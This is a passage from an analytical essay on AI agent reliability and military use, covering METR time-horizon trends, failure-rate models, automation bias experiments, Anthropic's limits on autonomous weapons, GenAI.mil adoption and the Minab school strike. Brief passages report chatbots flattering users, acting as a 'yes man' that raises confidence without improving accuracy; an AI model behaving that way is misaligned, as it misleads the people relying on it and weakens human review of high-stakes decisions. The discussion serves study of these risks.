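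In the original study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and calculated that if the trend held for real software work, AI would automate many month-long tasks within five years. Growth has since sped up to a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review.

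In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR described how quickly the limit moved. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and she guessed that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But even 5.3 hours would be more than five times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a year earlier, whereas doubling every seven months would have produced only a bit more than a threefold increase.

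The interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and many of the longest have estimated rather than measured human times. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By the fall it was relying on other evidence. In a summary published in November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks.

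The trend is better supported than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person's time differs from another's. A skeptic therefore has good reason to doubt that an agent "really" has a 12-hour horizon, but this doubt does little to weaken the claim that horizons are growing fast.

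### A half-life for AI agents

A horizon at 50 percent isn't much use to a commander, and METR's charts stop at 80 percent. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a way to estimate the rest. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

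S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the horizon at some other success rate q, set S(t) equal to q and take logarithms:

t = T × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

This gives 0.32T for 80 percent and 0.0145T for 99 percent. An agent with a ten-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a horizon of under nine minutes at 99 percent. The last two columns of the table show how long the horizon at the higher success rate would take to reach ten hours if all horizons grew at the same pace.

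| Success rate | Horizon, if the 50% horizon is 10 hours | Doublings needed to reach 10 hours | Time at 4 months per doubling | Time at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1.6 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 2.7 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 5.5 years |

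A skeptic can point out from the table that a system that seems able to do a day's work can be trusted with only a few minutes of it. An optimist can reply that closing this gap would take about six doublings of the task horizon, or two years at the recent pace. Each further nine of reliability takes a little over three more doublings. Martell's "five nines" would give a horizon of about half a second, which is too short to be a meaningful task length and mostly shows that the formula doesn't work at such high reliability.

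The calculation assumes that the 99 percent horizon grows as fast as the 50 percent one. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 212 days at 50 percent and 213 days at 80 percent, and METR expects higher success rates to follow a similar trend. But METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Some doublings may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Moving a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

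Ord also drew a conclusion that helps the skeptics. A constant failure rate would be expected if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task, so he inferred that the agents of early 2025 weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. People did better in the same data. They completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, which on Ord's model implies about 6 percent at 12 hours, yet they still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time at that length. They may have been better at fixing earlier errors, but Ord noted that the human curve averages strong and weak performers, which would flatten it even if nobody fixed anything. Since these skilled people failed half of the 90-minute tasks, flawless execution isn't a fair standard for machines.

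### Where the data depart from the model

Ord has since changed his mind. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes him as concluding in 2026 that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Zhao also cites an analysis by Hamilton, who fitted curves of the form

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

where k = 1 is Ord's original model and a smaller k means that failures come disproportionately early. Hamilton's estimates of k were between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and about 0.37 for people.

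If two agents both have a ten-hour horizon at 50 percent, the one whose failures are more concentrated early in a task will do better on very long tasks but worse on short ones. With k at 0.9, its 99 percent horizon is about 5 minutes, and with k at 0.6 it is about 31 seconds. Raising that horizon to ten hours would take roughly seven to ten doublings instead of six, or up to 3.4 years at the faster pace and 5.9 at the slower one. The estimate of two years for 99 percent therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve at task lengths where researchers have little data.

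Zhao's main result is that such curves can't show whether an agent grows steadier as it works. An agent might face equal numbers of easy tasks, on which it has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour without failing, and hard ones, on which it has a 10 percent chance. It would complete 50 percent of the one-hour tasks. At two hours it would complete 81 percent of the easy tasks and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall, while Ord's model would predict 25 percent. Judging by the averages, its failure rate would seem to have dropped, though on each task it stayed the same. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original essay.

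Zhao also found that the same step can become harder in a longer task. Two open models carried out chains of simple arithmetic in which each result fed into the next. When the chain had 24 steps, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, got every step right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same chain continued to step 48, it got the first 24 steps right in only 573 of 800. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to explain most of the difference. Small models doing arithmetic are very different from agents doing research, but for this kind of task, the result undercuts the compounding argument's assumption that steps fail independently at a fixed rate, and shows that the argument is too optimistic.

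When Zhao had the model start again from the correct value at step 24, its error rate on the second half fell to about that of a short task. Someone who can verify intermediate results can therefore cut a long chain into short ones. If a person checks a 100-step plan after every ten steps, and each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, on average only about one of the ten blocks will need to be redone. This requires ten careful checks by someone who knows what the right answer looks like.

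### Consistency measured apart from accuracy

Two agents can have the same success rate but differ greatly in how reliable they are. Suppose both complete half of their tasks, but one always succeeds on the same half, while the other has an even chance on every task. An officer can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second might fail at a task it completed yesterday. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) attempts to measure this kind of difference. It treats reliability as separate from accuracy, and one of its measures is outcome consistency, or whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of the computer scientists whom Webster lists as AGI skeptics, helped write it.

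METR's repeated runs show that real agents fall between the two extremes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. "Every time" usually means only six runs, so it gives a commander limited evidence of how consistent the agent would be over many more.

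Requiring repeated success shortens the horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of how long a task can be for an agent to have an even chance of completing it four times out of four. Averaged over models, that length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. It would be 4 times shorter if every task of a given length were equally hard and Ord's model held, and no shorter if agents were perfectly consistent. Much of what looks like unreliability is therefore a stable inability to do certain tasks, which is easier for a military user to tolerate, provided someone identifies those tasks in advance.

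### Agents doing real research

METR's tasks are tidy. The best public evidence on messier work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which covers how the company's own researchers use agents. According to The Rundown AI, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

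By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. At that level of success, the length of task agents could complete more than doubled in seven months. But the mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The figures also depart from Ord's original model in the way later work would predict. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so 46 percent on the shorter tasks would mean 21 percent on the longer ones, but the actual figure was 35 percent. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, and OpenAI's agents face such a mixture. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding jobs for the software that runs finished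 models. Nobody could have predicted that gap from task length alone.

People still fix many of the errors. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports earlier OpenAI figures from January to July, when more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. This seriously limits autonomy but limits usefulness much less, since a researcher who steps in once during a six-hour job still saves most of the six hours.

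The writer Ramez Naam thinks figures like OpenAI's show that METR's chart can't be trusted as a guide to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extends METR's trend using a broader index of benchmark scores and gets an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Ord's formula, applied to the 46 percent success rate on tasks of around three hours, would put OpenAI's 80 percent horizon nearer 50 minutes. So models may fall considerably further short of dependability on real work than Ord's model implies.

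Part of Naam's gap probably comes from differences in measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, and an insider would finish the same task faster, so a task that OpenAI's staff rate at two hours might take one of METR's testers much longer. An 80 percent horizon is also extremely sensitive to impossible tasks, as Naam discusses. If one delegated task in five were impossible as stated, no agent could reach 80 percent at any length, and every agent's horizon would be zero. People have completed most of METR's tasks. Still, a factor of 133 is large for these differences to explain, and other evidence from real work points in the same direction. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met Epoch's standard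 for employees.

### How far the results carry over to war

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and can be scored by software. Ord points out that they also involve no interaction with other agents and put little pressure on resources. Most headquarters staff work is the opposite in all these respects. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across fields.

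Models' judgment seems to lag behind. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' research judgment, even as the agents finished more of the work.

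The larger difference is how quickly mistakes show up. Faulty code usually fails within seconds, so an agent can fix it. A brigade sent by the wrong road may not run short of fuel until the third day, and a wrong guess about an enemy's intentions may never be discovered. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1 percent of its steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors when feedback is fast. It would complete 90 percent of its 100-step plans. If slow feedback cut the share it repaired to three in ten, it would complete only about half, even though it made errors at the same rate.

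An opponent can choose where errors occur, and can wreck a 100-step plan by spoiling a single essential step. If the plan would otherwise succeed 90 percent of the time and the opponent has an even chance of spoiling that step, the plan succeeds 45 percent of the time. Longer tasks also give the opponent more opportunities, because an agent that works for days reads more material that someone may have planted. METR's measurements don't include this kind of interference, although some of its tasks are in cybersecurity.

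Human staffs cope with late and false reports by revising the plan every day instead of carrying out a long plan without checking it. An agent could do the same, planning a few steps at a time and restarting from new reports. In Zhao's experiment, the restart worked because the model received the correct value. A headquarters often doesn't have the correct value, since it may not know where its own units are, let alone the enemy's.

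Some military work looks much more like METR's tasks. Maintaining software, finding flaws in the military's own networks, and routing supplies in peacetime all give fairly quick feedback, so recent progress there should carry over reasonably well. For campaign planning, even the pace of improvement is uncertain, because training works best where software can check the answers quickly. METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, starting from different levels, which is some reason to expect military planning to improve too. To measure that improvement directly, an armed force would have to time experienced staff officers on long planning problems against a live opponent and have umpires score agents on the same problems.

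## How much reliability a military use requires

A commander would learn from such a trial how often an agent fails, but the acceptable failure rate depends on the job. A model that gets one fact in a hundred wrong could save an officer hours on a training report, but if it picked targets, it could get the wrong people killed every week. A model can therefore be ready for one use and not another, so it makes little sense to call it ready or unready for war as a whole.

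### Weighing benefits against missed errors

As a first approximation, a military should use a system when

B > e × m × C

where B is the expected benefit of each use, e is the system's error rate, m is the share of errors that checks miss, and C is the cost of an error that gets through. The table applies this rule to one model with an error rate of 1 percent. All the figures are invented. The unit is an hour of a staff officer's time, which is a crude way to price a death but keeps the arithmetic simple.

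| Use | Benefit | Errors missed by checks | Cost of a missed error | Expected cost | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | 4 | 20% | 40 | 0.08 | 50% |
| Ranking targets | 20 | 10% | 10,000 | 10 | 2% |
| Releasing a weapon with no human check | 20 | 100% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% |

The last column is B / (m × C), the error rate at which benefit and expected cost are equal. The model could be wrong half the time and still be worth using for drafts, but it would have to get 499 out of 500 decisions right to be worth using to release weapons.

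A missed error does as much harm in ranking targets as in releasing a weapon, because a wrong strike kills the same people whoever chose the target. Ranking passes the test only because reviewers catch nine errors in ten. If they caught half, the expected harm from ranking would rise from 10 to 50, and ranking would fail too.

The benefit should include any errors the system prevents. If officers ranking targets by hand got 2 percent wrong and the same reviewers checked their work, the expected loss would be 20, compared with 10 for the model. Switching to the model would then make sense even if it saved no time.

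Each label in the table also covers very different jobs. Pentagon officials boasted in June of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). But the analysis that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship was also a report. Weapons vary as much. The Phalanx guns that warships have carried for decades can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, because a sailor might react too late and few harmless objects approach a ship that way.

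The rule has limits. Under the laws of war, commanders must take feasible precautions to verify each target, even if the average over many strikes looks good. Applying the rule also requires knowing e and m, and the strictest critics doubt that anyone knows them.

### Cummings on weapons and Khlaaf on advice

Missy Cummings proposes the strictest limit in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. She would bar generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon, and she doesn't consider it ready even to assist with one. She would keep the ban until researchers can reliably predict hallucinations and developers have physical test ranges.

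Cummings calls generative AI "arguably at TRL 9", the top of the technology readiness scale, for commercial office work. She also treats risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its consequence, which is close to the rule above. But she thinks nobody can estimate that risk for a weapon, because we don't know when a model will hallucinate, and operators who face many false reports under time pressure will stop checking them properly.

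Her doubts about the numbers are reasonable, since it would take about 1,500 trials without a failure to show that a weapon met the invented limit of 0.2 percent. But the rule strictly requires knowing only how often a system hallucinates, not predicting each hallucination. An insurer can set a premium without predicting which house will burn down, as long as it knows how many do. In war, a rate measured in one battle may not hold in the next, because the mix of cases may be very different.

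Cummings blames hurried development. In levels 4 to 6 of the readiness scale, engineers test a technology until they understand how it fails. Military drones had 30 years of research and development before the Predator deployed in 1995. Self-driving cars had four years of military research and six of commercial research before their first limited service, and generative AI had six years of commercial research and no military research. In this paper Cummings says only that generative AI missed out on longer periods in the middle levels, though people quote her as saying it skipped them. Years are a poor measure of testing for a product with millions of users, but her complaint holds for weapons because office use reveals little about how a model would handle one.

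Much of her evidence on ability is out of date. She cites success rates for GPT-4 of roughly 12 percent on planning tasks and 10.3 percent on route planning, but GPT-4 is now several generations old. Her examples from self-driving cars have lasted better, because they show how a system can fail even when its sensors work. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the bus, but its software had effectively filtered out the bus's rear half. She doesn't compare the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers, however. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that self-driving cars have far fewer fatal accidents, though he gives no figures either.

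Khlaaf would hold decision support to the same standard of reliability as autonomous weapons. She calls the distinction between the two superficial in practice, because often the only difference is a person who is likely to defer to the machine. She argues that if Anthropic admits its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable for decision support. She adds that generative AI is often only 50 percent accurate, but she gives no source for the figure, and accuracy varies widely with the task.

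Khlaaf's argument amounts to a claim that m, the share of errors reviewers miss, is close to 100 percent. With the invented figures, though, ranking targets stops being worthwhile once m exceeds 20 percent. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments can test Khlaaf's claim by measuring how many mistakes people catch.

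### How many mistakes people catch

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that usually alerted them when an event needed a response. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to raise an alert, students who had it noticed 59 percent of the events, while students without it noticed 97 percent.

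Language models seem to have a similar effect. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* describes Wharton School research in which people relied on a chatbot's judgment even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave ran the experiments on 1,372 people and secretly controlled whether the chatbot answered reasoning puzzles correctly. In one experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong.

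If those effects held at every level of accuracy, people would gain on average from any chatbot that was right more than 37.5 percent of the time. That is a good argument for using one on puzzles, where a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but not on targets, where in the invented example a missed error does 500 times as much harm as a use does good.

Horowitz and Kahn also studied automation bias in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias leveled off among those who knew the most. Training could therefore reduce m, although a short course might only replace useful suspicion with misplaced trust.

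A model that flatters its user also weakens the check. Defense One reports that Princeton researchers found a popular chatbot's default manner made people more confident while bringing them "no closer to the truth". An officer who already suspects that a building is a command post may mistake the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion.

None of these experiments tested officers reviewing targets. Officers have more training than students and far more at stake, but in a war they may also have less time. The evidence makes Khlaaf's concern credible but does not show that m is close to 100 percent. A headquarters could easily measure m by including known errors in a target list during an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they project pictures of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether screeners notice them.

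Better models might make the checking worse. *From Reliability to Fit*, by Anthony Pfaff, recounts an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If a system is wrong in 5 percent of cases and wary reviewers miss one in ten of its errors, five errors get through per 1,000 cases. A better system that is wrong in 1 percent of cases lets six through if relaxed reviewers miss six in ten of its errors. The effect has a limit, because a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases lets through only one error even if nobody checks anything.

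### Anthropic's limit and the Pentagon's hurry

Anthropic distinguishes between military uses of AI with human review and those without it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use of the company's models. The chief executive replied publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things, and called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy". But he refused to supply weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, because frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also refused to allow mass domestic surveillance, mainly for reasons unrelated to reliability.

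Amodei's argument is about the present. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable enough. So he accepts conclusion 3a for one use without suggesting that better systems are far off.

The line makes sense if human reviewers catch most errors, but the company's staff weren't sure that its models were ready for every permitted use. Defense One reports that one official's main worry was that Anthropic hadn't validated the model for compiling target lists. The company also couldn't estimate m or C, because it had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools. It learned only afterward that the military had used the tools to help plan the January raid into Venezuela.

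The Pentagon's argument for speed is mostly about B. In a January strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

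Speed is worth a great deal if a faster enemy would otherwise win. In the invented example, releasing a weapon without a check would break even if each use were worth 100 hours instead of 20. A use may well be worth that much when a missile is seconds away from a ship, but this is much less likely for a strike on a fixed compound, which will still be there after a check. The memo applies one judgment about speed to everything from office software to "kill chain execution", although the benefit of speed differs hugely among them.

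The memo orders measurements of both AI's effect on missions and how fast units adopt it. But a military also needs testing to estimate e, so a commander who skips it can't tell whether the benefit exceeds the expected harm. Calling the delay from testing a risk is fair only if someone also estimates the risk that the test would have revealed.

### Pfaff's argument about fit

Pfaff, who directs strategic research at the Army War College, thinks reliability is the wrong standard for much of a staff's work. In his August 2026 commentary, he borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery, such as how an enemy government will respond to a blockade, has no objectively correct solution. Plans, like the choices in the crisis games,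 have no clear error rate, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a chance correlation.

Pfaff would judge the people and machines as one system, by how well it fits its surroundings. A staff would ask whether the system presents the relevant facts without overloading anyone, whether it produces plausible explanations that can guide action, and whether it revises its conclusions when events contradict them. The staff would repeat these questions in every round of decisions and watch for drift. He compares the system to a predator, which needn't catch all its prey, "just enough to survive".

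Pfaff is right that a model's error rate alone can't determine whether a military should use it. In the rule, m and B both depend on the reviewers as much as on the machine. But he proposes no scale for measuring fit and no minimum level below which a commander should refuse a system. His comparison also leaves out the consequences of errors, since a lion that misses a zebra only goes hungry for a while. And many of the questions on which lives depend are puzzles with right answers, such as whether a building contains a school. Reliability is still the proper standard for those questions.

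### GenAI.mil and the Iran war

The Pentagon adopted AI quickly while this argument went on. At the start of Trump's second term, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). Staff had built 100,000 AI agents with GenAI.mil, and the department plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week, so officials may be counting users in different ways.

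Most of this is probably office work, which requires less reliability. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), the retired Army pilot Crispin Burke says a chatbot can produce a 70 percent solution from scratch in seconds, but users need to know the subject well to catch its hallucinations. He also worries that senior officers, who already hear less honest advice as they rise, now have a "yes man" on call.

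Small error rates add up at this scale. If half a million people each asked ten questions a day and 1 percent of the answers were wrong, there would be 50,000 errors a day. If users caught nine in ten, 5,000 would still get through. These figures are again invented. Most such errors would do no harm, but the few that reached someone who can order a ship boarded would be dangerous. Cameron Stanley, who now holds Martell's old job, said that AI going into everything "scares me", but his main fear was running short of computing capacity.

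AI was used more directly in killing during the Iran war. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Stanley explained in March that the system also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed ways to do it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

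Accounts of Claude's part in this conflict differ. The Decoder says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The two may be describing the same work, but the difference matters because an officer who investigates a point of interest does more checking than one who approves a finished target.

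### The school in Minab

The Iranian school that a missile hit on February 28, the first day of the war, was the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. According to O'Connor, the strike killed 156 civilians, including the 120 children. The press reported in March that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault.

Several accounts attribute the error to old data and the people who maintained it. The intelligence analyst's overlooked note about the site dated from 2019, according to The Decoder. The official target database had no link to the tool that held the note. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. The imagery was seven years old. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, writes that the compound was probably on a list the military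 had compiled over decades. AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed ones like this. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

Albergotti also argues that AI probably wouldn't have made this mistake, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school. That is plausible, and an automatic search like this sounds well worth adding, but it is untested. To judge its value, the military would have to run it over a whole target list and count the schools it found, the schools it missed and the false alarms.

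Later reports put more weight on haste and on reliance on software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN in July that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the target-development platform displayed the alerts. The headline of IBTimes UK's September article, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), goes further than its text, which says an unreleased review found several contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to staff working to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system. Outlook India reported that month that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

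The accounts are compatible. Stale data explains how a school came to be on a target list, while haste, thin staffing and reliance on software could explain why nobody took it off. In the terms of the rule, the error came from a database that people maintained, and the later reports are about m.

The ignored alerts make it harder to argue that people relied too heavily on the software. If CNN's sources are right, people overrode the software's warnings, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. They may still have trusted the target list too much because it appeared in a polished modern system, but no published account establishes that.

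Cummings says AI weapons could succeed in, for example, a strike on a building on a sunny day, because so little about it is uncertain. But much can still be uncertain in such a strike, as at Minab, where the missile seems to have hit the building precisely and the military was wrong about who was inside.

Nobody outside the government can yet say whether Maven or Claude ranked or recommended this target, whether commanders carried out the optional check of the underlying intelligence, or who dismissed the warnings. Lawmakers told reporters that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigative report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to KEYT. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by November 26, so the public evidence doesn't yet support citing Minab as either a proven failure of AI or a purely human one.

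Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterward, whether a person or a machine decides. AI that copies current procedures can make the same kinds of errors faster. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, an error that investigators blamed on an overwhelmed crew.

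### Adoption and strategic effect

Armed forces are using AI for jobs that Cummings and Khlaaf say it isn't ready for, but that doesn't prove them wrong. A staff notices right away when AI saves it hours, but may discover an error months later or never. Some people also use these tools because their superiors want them to. GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users are evidence that it is available and probably convenient, but very weak evidence about its error rate.

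Hitting targets quickly did not win the war either. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. John Arquilla, a historian of strategy, judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) that air power failed yet again, even with AI's help.

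An unreliable system can still change the course of a war. The strikes that Maven supported on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader. Mistakes can have strategic effects too. After Minab, more than 120 House Democrats and 46 senators demanded answers from the Pentagon, Air Force Times reports. The House members asked whether AI had picked the school as a target. In November, Iran's ambassador was still criticizing America's military use of AI at the UN Security Council.

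## Whether unreliability today is evidence about timelines

The disputes over GenAI.mil and the Minab strike concern systems that armed forces already use, so they don't depend on a forecast of AGI. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), an essay published by Lawfare, is the fullest attempt in the security debate to argue from the mistakes of current systems that AGI isn't close. It responds to *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, before the end of the decade.

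### Kannegieter's argument

Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research and speed up its own development. Kannegieter replies that research involves problems nobody has solved, so a system that does it must reason beyond its training data, which LLMs can't do. He thinks they only match patterns in text, and cites four failures as evidence. Models that had learned "A is B" couldn't readily infer that B is A. GPT-4 never got above 10 percent accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. The best model scored 43 percent on ARC, a test of abstract, wordless visual puzzles, while people averaged 84 percent. Models that could write code failed when asked to make a simple change to it.

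He also argues that an AI researcher that hallucinated even a small share of its findings, and then built on them, would soon be useless. Nobody, he writes, would get into a self-driving car that was right 90 percent of the time. In 2024 nobody had a solution to hallucination, and even Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called it "an inherent feature" of LLMs.

Kannegieter also anticipates the reply that models will improve once they have tools and time to reason. He argues that internet access won't enable a model to identify reliable sources, and that breaking a problem into steps helps only if the model picks the right steps. In his view, judging sources and choosing steps both require the general intelligence that the tools are supposed to supply.

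He says that none of the obstacles is inherently unsolvable, and concludes only that removing them will take new methods and more time than Aschenbrenner allows. Even a ten-year delay would matter, because it would give researchers more time to work on safety. He also argues that good training data may run out, but that argument would hold even if the models never made a mistake.

### What became of the limits he cited

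The ARC score, 43 percent on the first version of the test, went out of date fastest. After a third version launched in March 2026, The Decoder described the first two as effectively saturated, largely because of better software around the models. Entries in the annual ARC competition, whose winning programs can run offline, took a little longer to reach high scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in December 2026. These programs don't need a huge data center. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that used an open-source language model and scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard after running for twelve hours on four graphics processors.

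The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games with no instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve every game, but every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which still scored below 1 percent in the spring. A skeptic could reasonably have called that a structural limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the foundation's standard software. It scored 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

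| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 43% (July 2024) | Effectively saturated (by March 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2, competition entries | 24% (2025) | 91% (December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Below 1% (March 2026) | 81% (December 2026) |

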